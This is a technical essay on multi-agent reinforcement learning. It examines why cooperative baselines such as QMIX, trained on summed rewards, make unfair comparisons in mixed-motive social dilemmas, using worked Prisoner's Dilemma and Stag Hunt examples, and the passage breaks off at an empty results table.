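# Comparing cooperative and mixed-motive learning algorithms: why cooperative baselines fail and what a fair test requires

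## Fully cooperative games, mixed-motive games and the rewards agents train on

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents learn in a shared environment. At every step, each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward over time. Much of the field deals with teams, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, in which all agents receive the same reward, based on how well the whole group is doing. In other problems, each agent has its own reward, and an action that raises one agent's reward may lower another's. Researchers who propose a method for agents with separate rewards often compare it with a well-known team algorithm, but it is not obvious what this comparison measures.

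*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) compares learning algorithms in a game called CleanUp-Lite. Two agents move around a four-by-five grid with an orchard along one column and a river along another. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow less often as the river gets dirtier. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple and no reward for removing dirt. Cleaning helps both agents, but an agent that learns only from its own reward gets no direct signal to clean.

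Morri and colleagues used QMIX as their cooperative baseline. QMIX learns a single value for the group from a single group reward, so it cannot learn from a separate reward for each agent. They trained it on the sum of the two agents' rewards, while each agent in their own method learned only from its own reward. With the summed reward, a cleaner earns 1 whenever its partner picks an apple. QMIX played on the same grid as its competitors but learned from different rewards, so any gap in the results could come from the algorithm, the reward, or both.

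### One reward for all, or one for each

The usual model of such problems is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted. Each agent i has a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), where s is the current state and a lists all the agents' actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Agent i looks for the policy that maximises its expected return, the sum over time of γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ). Because a includes everyone's actions, one agent's return depends on what the others do. In most of the games below, agents observe only part of the state.

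The reward functions determine whether a game is fully cooperative, zero-sum or mixed-motive. In a fully cooperative game, every agent receives the same reward at every step, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, so whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed (Kim and Sycara, 2025, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*). Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Teammates who care only about winning play a fully cooperative game among themselves. If each also gets a bonus for every goal he scores, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a striker may now do better by shooting than by passing to a better-placed teammate.

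The term "cooperative" is not used uniformly. Du and colleagues also apply it to a variant in which agents have different reward functions but jointly try to maximize the average reward. That variant combines the payoffs of a mixed-motive game with a team objective, which is in effect the setup QMIX had in CleanUp-Lite.

### Social dilemmas and how to draw them

Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which agents gain by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In the simplest ones, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. A player gets R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when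 players have at least one of two temptations to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1 has both greed and fear. The Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, has only fear. In the version in Leibo and colleagues' paper, R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, so a hunter does best by cooperating if the partner also cooperates, but gets nothing by cooperating alone.

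Clean Up has no button for "cooperate". Cooperation there is a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps, and an agent has to learn how to carry it out. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, restate it for their suite of nine games. Write C(k) for the average payoff of an agent that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for the payoff of one that defects. The conditions are then:

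1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(n − 1) > D(0).
2. Everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator: C(n − 1) > C(0).
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating, D(k) > C(k), when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

Both papers write these conditions in terms of the total number of cooperators, so one term is the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none, which is undefined. Counting only the other agents fixes this. The longer definition also drops the requirement 2R > T + S, which excludes two-player games where a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. Dropping it matters in Clean Up, where the total may be highest when one agent only cleans and another only picks apples, as Morri and colleagues point out for their version. A group can therefore reach its best score with very unequal shares.

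A Schelling diagram plots C(k) and D(k) against k. At each k, the higher line shows which choice gives a single agent more reward, given what the others are doing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gets 1 for defecting and −1 for cooperating when the other defects, and 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating when the other cooperates. The defection line is therefore always higher, and mutual defection is the only stable outcome. In the Stag Hunt, defecting still gives more when the other player defects (1 against 0), but cooperating gives more when the other cooperates (4 against 3). The lines cross, so mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both stable. In Guo and colleagues' diagram of Clean Up, at least three agents must cooperate to get the river clean enough for apples to grow. The diagram also shows greed, since once enough others clean, an agent that leaves the work to them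 gets more reward than they do.

Drawing the curves for a game of this size requires actual policies. To obtain them, Hughes and colleagues modified the game Clean Up by removing some agents' ability to clean and giving the rest a small group reward. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on everyone's summed reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In both cases, the diagram describes the game together with those particular policies, and it can contradict the game's label. Guo and colleagues list their game Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in their measured diagram an agent does better by cooperating when its partner cooperates, which is never true of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They list another game, Coop Mining, as a Stag Hunt but measure mainly greed in it, whereas a Stag Hunt has only fear.

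### The games that recur

In Clean Up, each apple collected from an orchard gives a reward of 1. Apples grow only while someone keeps a distant river clean, and in most versions cleaning carries no reward or penalty. In Commons Harvest, each apple also gives a reward of 1, but apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that the group strips bare never recovers. Coins has two players, each with a colour. A player receives 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

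The suite by Guo and colleagues includes spatial games similar to the two matrix games. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone for a reward of 1, or gold for 8 each if two to four of them dig within three steps of one another. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, four agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one agent zaps another, the mix of tokens each carries determines their payoffs from the matrix with entries 3, −1, 5 and 1.

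Scores from two papers are comparable only if the rules match, and games with the same name can have different rules. Hughes and colleagues start each episode of Clean Up with a river so dirty that no apple can grow, and give agents a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1. Guo and colleagues leave the river clean for the first 50 steps. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents lose 1 reward each time they fire the cleaning beam, rather than simply earning nothing for cleaning. In Commons Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is two to five times as high in the 2018 version as in the 2025 one, depending on how many apples are left nearby.

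### Two families of methods

Team algorithms have to cope with the fact that a common reward does not reveal whose action earned it. This is the credit assignment problem. It can produce lazy agents, which learn to do little because the others' work already pays them. Four algorithms of this family turn up again and again as baselines:

- VDN (value decomposition networks) learns a value for each agent and adds these up to a team value.
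- QMIX combines the agents' values through a neural network in which the team value can never fall when one agent's value rises.
- COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares what an agent did with the average of what it might have done instead.
- MAPPO extends PPO, a standard learning algorithm for single agents, with a value estimate that takes in information from all agents.

All four use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents use joint information while they learn and afterwards each acts on its own observations. They are usually contrasted with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs plain PPO and treats the others as part of the environment.

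Methods for mixed-motive games mostly keep each agent's separate reward and add to it. The inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues subtracts one penalty when others earn more than the agent and another when they earn less. Social influence rewards an agent for having a causal effect on what others do. Social value orientation gives each agent a target ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle, and penalises departures from it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of learned incentives, in which agents learn to reward one another. An apple picker, for instance, can learn that rewarding a cleaner brings in more apples.

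Guo and colleagues include a simpler method, reward exchange, in their suite. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s times the average reward of the others. Setting s = 1 gives individual reward, while s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, gives every agent the group average, which is collective reward.

### Training reward, training information and score

The reward an agent trains on, the information it receives during training, and the score researchers use to judge the result can vary independently. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) separates them with unusual care. Its agents receive each other's observations and actions but never each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward, applies it to the others' observations and actions, and adds the resulting estimate to its learning signal. Kim and Sycara's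 agents, by contrast, share their rewards but no other information.

| Method | Trains on | Receives about others in training | Scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, Hughes and colleagues | Own reward minus penalties for inequality | Their recent rewards | Collective return, equality, sustainability |
| Learned incentives, Yang and colleagues | Own reward plus payments from others | Their actions, and their policies or a learned model of them | Collective return |
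| Gradient adjustment, Kim and Sycara | Own and collective reward, as two objectives | Their rewards | A measure that combines total and fairness |
| Self-referenced preferences, Mohamed and colleagues | Own reward plus an estimate of how others fare | Their observations and actions | Collective return, return of the worst-off agent |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation, Morri and colleagues | Own reward | Their actions | Total reward, equality, apples per unit of dirt cleaned |

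Papers often fail to distinguish the three. The name MAPPO, for example, specifies what information the value estimate uses but not which reward the agents train on. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark in which each algorithm controls five agents, QMIX and VDN learn from team reward, while one version of MAPPO learns from per-agent rewards and another from team reward. Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO's centralised value function helps encourage prosocial behaviour. More information can make the value estimate more accurate, but if it estimates the agent's own future reward, the agent still has no reason to clean a river for somebody else's benefit.

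The reward agents train on can differ from the score used to evaluate them. Researchers can score any group of agents by collective return, the total or average reward the group earns in an episode, even if the agents never trained on it. Training reward and score can also differ for a single agent. Under collective reward, a full-time cleaner receives substantial training reward from the apples others pick, while its own return in the game stays near zero, an outcome that Kim and Sycara single out as unfair.

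A score can also affect training when it is used to choose an algorithm's settings. Morri and colleagues tuned every algorithm for the highest cumulative reward, so even their self-interested baselines used settings chosen to benefit the group.

Papers scale "collective return" differently. Kim and Sycara average over agents, while Hughes and colleagues divide the total by the length of the episode. The choice makes no difference to a ranking within one game when the return is used as a score, but it might matter when the return is used as a training signal. Dividing by the number of agents leaves the best policies unchanged, but learning algorithms can be sensitive to the size of the reward. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, multiplying the reward by ten helped both QMIX and a variant of VDN more than any other change in the search.

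### What it means to train a baseline on collective reward

Training a baseline on collective reward means replacing each agent's reward, before learning, with the sum or average of all agents' rewards. The map, actions, apples and score stay the same, but the agents now learn a fully cooperative game. In Coins, an agent trained on individual reward gets 1 for taking its partner's coin. If it is trained on the sum, it gets 1 − 2 = −1 because the partner loses 2, so it no longer has an incentive to take the coin.

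Authors train on the summed reward for several reasons. VDN, QMIX and COMA require a single team reward, and the sum provides one. The sum can help the baseline learn, since agents trained on individual reward may never learn to clean. It can also serve as a reference point for how much the group could earn. Yang and colleagues use it this way. They hold that algorithms for fully cooperative games may not be applied to social dilemmas, yet they also train a central controller that is "(unfairly) allowed to optimize joint reward" and treat its result as an approximate upper bound. These positions are compatible, because a reference point does not have to be a competing solution. Such a bound is only approximate, since in the Clean Up runs of Guo and colleagues, agents that kept part of their own reward earned more than agents trained on the full collective reward.

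Hughes and colleagues rejected the joint-reward baseline because they wanted to know how altruism can arise in individual agents, and training on a joint reward presupposes altruism. They also objected that it gives agents rewards they did nothing to earn, a problem that grows with the size of the group; that real agents may keep their rewards private; and that agents trained this way overfit to their partners. The first objection rules out joint reward for their question, but it matters little to an engineer who owns all the agents and simply wants the most apples. The other three concern how well joint reward works and whether anyone could use it, and experiments can test at least the claims about unearned rewards and overfitting.

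Such experiments must vary the reward while keeping everything else fixed. The benchmark in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) allows this by storing the game's payoffs separately from the reward that agents learn from. The user can set the reward to private, cooperative, or an integrated mode based on how much each agent depends on the others. Pant and Yu trained the same 16 algorithms in all 20 of their environments under each setting. By contrast, comparing QMIX trained on summed rewards with a new method trained on individual rewards changes both the algorithm and the reward.

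## Theory: what cooperative methods assume, and what changes when rewards differ

Part of the difference between a team algorithm trained on summed rewards and a self-interested learner follows from their formulas alone. VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO each use a single reward r, which all agents share. From where r appears in each formula, we can work out what happens when separate rewards r₁, …, rₙ replace it, and how summing those rewards changes the game.

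### Where the shared reward enters

VDN and QMIX extend Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, the return it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step, the agent moves this value towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A team could learn values for joint actions in the same way, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and after training each agent has to choose its action on its own.

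Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by assuming that the team's value is a sum of one value per agent:

Q(τ, a) = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

Here a is the list of all the agents' actions, and τᵢ is agent i's own history of observations and actions. VDN reduces the squared difference between Q(τ, a) and the target r + γ max Q(τ′, a′), where r is a single reward for the whole team and the primes mark the next step. The separate Qᵢ have no targets of their own. Only their sum is trained to match the target, so they need not equal any agent's expected return.

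QMIX has the same target but a more flexible way of combining the values. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a mixing network, a small neural network f:

Q(τ, a) = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX enforces this inequality, called the monotonicity constraint, by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. A second set of networks computes those weights from the full state s, which is available only during training.

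Both constraints serve the same purpose, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, stated as the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q(τ, a) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ))

The condition requires that when every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. Sums and monotonic functions always satisfy it, but so do many functions that are neither. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) still uses the condition as a foundation, again deriving it from the structures of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN.

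COMA and MAPPO adjust the agents' policies directly. Both are actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a value estimate that guides learning and plays no part afterwards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train one critic Q(s, a) for the whole team on the shared reward. Each agent then makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage:

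Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It runs over the actions a′ᵢ that agent i might have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy πᵢ, while the others' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed. The baseline builds on the older idea of difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what the team would have received had agent i taken some default action. Difference rewards usually need an extra simulation for each agent, whereas COMA gets the comparison from its critic.

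MAPPO uses the objective of PPO, in which each agent maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, so that one update cannot change the policy too much. The reward enters through the advantage A, whose simplest estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s). MAPPO and IPPO differ only in the information that the value function V takes in. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran both on a common reward, so the "independent" in IPPO does not mean that each agent trains on its own reward. In their football experiments, the common reward was itself the sum of the players' individual rewards.

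### What happens on individual rewards

VDN and QMIX train on a single shared reward, but a mixed-motive game gives each of its n agents a separate one. If the target uses agent 1's reward, all agents learn to maximize agent 1's reward. If each Qᵢ has its own target and reward, there is no joint value left to decompose, and the method becomes independent Q-learning, in which every agent learns alone. Summing the rewards gives the single reward these methods need, but the agents then learn from the collective reward instead of their individual ones. Value decomposition therefore fails on individual rewards because of how it is defined, before performance is measured.

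A central critic is easier to adapt, because each agent can have its own critic. MADDPG (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*) gives agent i a critic that takes all agents' actions as input but learns only from rᵢ, so the agents' rewards can differ or even conflict. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) notes that MAPPO has the same flexibility.

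Giving a critic information about every agent probably won't make the agents more cooperative. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that central and decentralised critics, once converged, give the policies the same expected gradient. A decentralised critic learns the average of the central critic's values over whatever the other agents may have observed and done. With a central critic, the policy update does that averaging instead, over many samples. The proof assumes a shared reward, but the averaging works the same way whichever return the critic estimates, so the result should carry over to agents that each have their own critic and reward. If defecting gives an agent a higher return on average, both kinds of critic push its policy towards defecting.

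Even when agents shared a reward, the central critic's extra information did not help them coordinate. Lyu and colleagues used the Climb Game, in which the best joint action earns a reward of 11 but one kind of mismatch earns −30. With a partner who chooses at random, an agent averages −6.3 if it plays its part of the best joint action and 3.7 if it plays a safer action. A central critic quickly learns that 11 is available, yet agents with either kind of critic settled on the safer action.

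The two critics do differ in how much noise they add to policy updates. In another of their games, two agents make breakfast, and cereal is worth 3 with milk but nothing with vodka. If the partner picks at random, a decentralised critic's estimate for cereal is always 1.5, while a central critic's is 3 or 0 depending on the partner's choice. Lyu and colleagues proved that policy updates from a central critic are at least as noisy as those from a decentralised one. The central critic itself learns more steadily, however, because its targets do not vary with choices it has no information about. Many implementations give the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories, which can introduce further bias and variance, according to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024). A central critic may therefore help or hurt learning, depending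 on the environment, but it does not change the gain from defecting.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma after summing

Summing the rewards does remove that gain. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, −1, 5 and 1 shows how:

| Agent's action | Partner's action | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | −1 | 4 |
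| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 2 and gives its partner 4, whatever the partner does. Defecting therefore always earns the agent 2 more in individual reward. Cooperating raises the summed reward by 2, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects, because the sum includes the partner's gain as well as the agent's loss.

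VDN fits the summed game exactly by giving each agent a value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, since 3 + 3 = 6, 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. Each agent picks the action with the higher value, so both cooperate. Any competent learner would do the same, because summing the rewards before training turns the dilemma into a different game, in which cooperation dominates.

COMA's formula shows the same effect without a change of algorithm. Suppose both agents choose at random. If the partner cooperates, the summed critic gives 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, the baseline is 5, and cooperating has an advantage of +1. If the partner defects, the values are 4 and 2, the baseline is 3, and the advantage is again +1. If the agent instead has a critic for its own reward, the values are 3 and 5 when the partner cooperates and −1 and 1 when it defects, so the advantage of cooperating is −1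 in both cases. The baseline removes all the noise from the partner's choice, which here only makes the push towards defection more consistent.

### The Stag Hunt after summing

Summing rewards helps less in a Stag Hunt. In one version, two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts hare with probability p, an agent maximizing its individual reward expects 4(1 − p) from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare once p exceeds 1/4.

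The summed rewards are 8 for two stag hunters, 3 for one of each and 6 for two hare hunters. Stag is now worth 8(1 − p) + 3p = 8 − 5p, and hare is worth 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p. The agent switches to hare once p exceeds 5/8. It keeps hunting stag with a much less reliable partner than before, because its reward now includes the partner's loss if it abandons a stag hunt. Both agents receive the same reward, so their interests no longer conflict, but there are still two stable outcomes. A pair that starts out hunting mostly hare will settle on hare and receive 6 instead of 8.

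Whether a coordination problem remains after summing the rewards depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues, two hare hunters get only 1 each, so the summed reward is 8 if both players hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does, so summing removes the coordination problem too. The problem remains only if two hare hunters earn more in total than a mismatched pair.

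The sums 8, 3, 3 and 6 also violate QMIX's monotonicity constraint. If an agent's own value is higher for stag than for hare, the team value must be at least as high with stag, whatever the partner does. But the team does better with stag when the partner hunts stag (8 against 3) and with hare when the partner hunts hare (6 against 3). Rashid and colleagues give an example with the same structure, with team payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8. QMIX cannot represent these payoffs, but it still finds the best joint action and its correct value.

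That also holds for the summed Stag Hunt if all four joint actions occur equally often in training. The closest monotonic fit then gives 8 to the joint stag hunt and 4 to everything else. However, the best fit depends on how often the agents choose each action. Suppose each agent hunts hare independently with probability p, and the networks fit the resulting samples as closely as their structure allows. VDN then ranks hare first once p exceeds 5/8, the same threshold as for an agent learning alone on the summed reward. For QMIX the threshold is about 0.68, so its extra flexibility helps very little in this game.

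### Why a summed reward is noisier in larger groups

In both matrix games, two agents can learn the sums from a few samples. In a larger group, the sum contains many rewards that have nothing to do with a given agent's latest action. Suppose an agent compares cleaning with waiting, and cleaning raises the expected sum by Δ. Suppose also that each of the n rewards in the sum varies independently with variance σ². The sum then has variance nσ². After m tries of each action, the agent's estimate of the difference has mean Δ and variance 2nσ²/m. To bring the standard deviation of that estimate down to half of Δ, the agent needs

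m = 8nσ²/Δ²

tries of each action. If Δ equals σ, that makes 16 tries with two agents and 80 with ten.

Averaging the rewards does not help. It divides both the effect of cleaning and the standard deviation of the summed reward by n, so their ratio still falls as 1/√n. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proves that, as a team grows, its averaged reward converges to a constant and the information it carries about the agents' behaviour falls to zero. The reduced variation is an obstacle only because an agent's own effect on the reward shrinks faster than the noise.

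The calculation assumes that agents' rewards are uncorrelated and that Δ stays fixed as the group grows, and either assumption can fail. Rewards may rise and fall together, for instance when a dirty river lowers every picker's reward at once. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the variance of one agent's gradient depends on the variance of every agent's advantage estimate and on the covariance of every pair, so positive covariances make the noise grow faster than n. Δ may also grow, since a cleaner in a larger group benefits more pickers.

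Radke and colleagues use a model with two places to show how sharing rewards can help. Visiting the first place gives no reward but makes a reward r available at the second. An agent that learns only from its own reward receives 0 for that visit. In a team of n that averages its rewards, the agent receives at least r/n if a teammate is collecting at the second place, which is more likely in a larger team. Sharing thus rewards the river cleaner immediately, but each additional teammate adds noise. The best team size is therefore intermediate, and in their experiments small teams mostly did best.

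The noise also affects policy gradients. An agent's update multiplies the direction that makes its action more likely by an estimate of how good the action was. Contributions from other agents that it cannot affect average out to zero over many updates, but they add variance to each one, as *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared updates from an exact central critic with updates from an exact decentralised one, and proved that the bound on the extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues give an extreme case in which N agents choose at random between two actions and earn a reward only if all choose alike, so each added agent halves the chance that a single try earns a reward.

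COMA's baseline is designed to remove this noise. If the team value is a sum of separate values, the other agents' terms appear in both halves of the advantage formula and cancel, leaving only agent i's own term minus its average. Kuba and colleagues confirm that the baseline removes the noise from the other agents, though the noise from the agent's own exploration remains. But the critic still has to learn its values from the noisy sum. Rashid and colleagues found that COMA performed much worse than QMIX, VDN and even independent Q-learning on a set of StarCraft combat tasks.

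Lazy agents can arise from this noise. If an agent receives nearly the same reward whether it works or waits, its estimates may not distinguish the two, so it may not learn to work. Sunehag and colleagues observed a different cause when a single learner controlled two agents. One agent learns something useful first, and the other's clumsy attempts then interfere with it and lower the team's reward. They compare this to a football team trained on goals scored, where the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

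A lazy agent behaves much like a free rider in Clean Up, but for a different reason. When agents are trained on summed reward, one that could help and doesn't is lowering its own reward, a mistake that better credit assignment could correct. An agent trained on individual reward may earn the most by leaving the cleaning to others, in which case better learning will make it a more consistent free rider. You can't tell from a low score alone which of the two is happening.

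### Value decomposition on its home ground

Value decomposition can fail even when agents share one reward. In the XOR game, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team gets a reward of 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that no method built on IGM can represent these payoffs. Suppose agent 1's values rank action 1 above action 2. By IGM, agent 1 must then play 1 in every best joint action, which excludes (2, 1) even though it gives the same reward as (1, 2). The same argument applies to agent 2. If neither agent ranks one action above the other, all four joint actions must count as equally good, even though two of them give a reward of 0.

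The theorem concerns what the values can represent, and a method with wrong values can still act well. But in this game, neither VDN nor QMIX does so reliably. With equal sampling, VDN's best fit is 1/2 for every joint action, so its values don't favor any action. QMIX has several equally good fits. Under some, the agents choose differently and get 1, but under others they choose alike and get 0.

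Fu and colleagues also proved that policy gradients can solve the game if each agent has its own policy. If both agents share one policy that plays action 1 with probability α, they choose different actions with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 1/2. Implementations often share one network among all agents to speed up learning, so this restriction matters in practice unless the network also receives an input that distinguishes the agents.

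Summing the rewards of a mixed-motive game can produce the same pattern. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the sums become 6, 8, 8 and 2. The group's total reward is now highest when one agent cooperates and the other defects, and it is the same whichever agent defects. A Clean Up group that needs one cleaner and one picker is similar, but exact ties are rare because the agents usually stand in different places, with one closer to the river.

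Two papers from 2025 loosen the restrictions of VDN and QMIX. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers every function satisfying IGM:

Q(τ, a) = w(τ, a) · f(u₁, …, uₙ) + b(τ)

Here uᵢ is the value of agent i's action minus the value of its best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The function f is 0 when all the uᵢ are 0 and negative otherwise (their sum works), w is any positive weight, and b is the value of the best joint action. The formula fits the summed Stag Hunt exactly with b = 8, u = 0 for stag and −1 for hare, and w = 5 for a mismatched pair and 1 for two hare hunters. It gives 8 for two stag hunters, 8 − 5 = 3 for a mismatched pair and 8 − 2 = 6 for two hare hunters. Baisero and colleagues added the formula to VDN and to QMIX as an extra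 layer, which improved both on StarCraft and cooking tasks. The formula cannot fit the XOR game, which is outside the IGM class.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, drop QMIX's constraint and rely on training to find values that satisfy IGM. In their experiments, this unconstrained QMIX reliably found the best joint action in matrix games and outperformed the monotonic version on larger benchmarks. They explain the result with a proof that, when agents mostly take the action they currently rate highest, any perfect fit that violates IGM is unstable, so learning moves away from it. The experiments are stronger support than the proof. The loss it analyses is a weighted sum of squared errors, so a perfect fit has zero loss, the lowest possible value, yet the proof requires that fit to be a saddle point, from which the loss could fall further. The analysis also assumes a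 single best joint action, so it would not cover the XOR game.

### Optimum and equilibrium

A joint policy is optimal for the group if no other joint policy gives a higher total return. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. When all agents share one reward, every optimum is an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating would raise the total above its maximum. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. In the summed Stag Hunt, two agents hunting hare are in equilibrium with a total of 6, because the total would fall to 3 if only one switched to stag. The optimum is 8, when both hunt stag.

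When agents have individual rewards, an outcome that maximises the summed reward may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two agents train on summed rewards until they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then each continues learning on its own reward. Each can now raise its return from 3 to 5 by defecting while the other cooperates, so the cooperation is unstable. In the Stag Hunt, two agents trained the same way keep hunting stag, because an agent that switched to hare would cut its own reward from 4 to 3. Whether behaviour learned on collective reward survives a return to individual reward therefore depends on the game.

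This instability may never matter to an engineer who trains all the agents and then freezes their policies, because the agents keep cooperating and the total of 6 accurately measures what the group earns. It does matter if the agents keep learning, or if different owners can replace their own agents with ones that earn them more.

In a game repeated over many rounds, self-interested agents can sometimes sustain cooperation by answering defection with defection, so that a defector loses later what it gains now. Agents that train together on summed rewards have little reason to learn to retaliate, because when one agent defects, the rewards sum to 4 if its partner cooperates and only 2 if its partner also defects. An agent that has learned to maximize the sum will keep cooperating with a defector, earning −1 in each round while the defector earns 5.

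## Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers can measure how much more a group earns when its agents learn from the summed reward by changing only the reward, keeping the game, the learning algorithm and its settings fixed, and comparing the collective returns. They have to measure this because they can't calculate it from the formulas alone. For example, if agents trained on the summed reward pick more apples than agents trained on individual reward, and the difference is larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds, then the change of reward caused it.

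### From individual to collective reward in steps

Reward exchange allows the same test at points between the two extremes. With n agents, agent i trains on

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where s is the share of its own reward that it keeps and the sum runs over the other agents j. The exchange only moves reward around, so the agents' training rewards always add up to what the group earned in the game. Guo and colleagues label each setting by the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own:

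ratio = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1))

Individual reward has a ratio of 0. Collective reward has a ratio of 1, because an apple is worth the same to an agent no matter who picks it. The share of its reward that an agent keeps depends on group size as well as the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent keeps two thirds of its reward with one partner and a quarter with six.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, −1, 5 and 1, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever the ratio of the weight on the partner's reward to the weight on the agent's own is above 0.5. Coins has the same threshold, because taking the partner's coin gives an agent 1 and the partner −2. Full collective reward weights both rewards equally, which is more sharing than either game requires to make cooperation the better choice.

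### Nine games at five ratios

Guo and colleagues trained IPPO at five ratios in each of their nine games. The table gives the mean collective return and its standard deviation.

| Game | Individual (0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Collective (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
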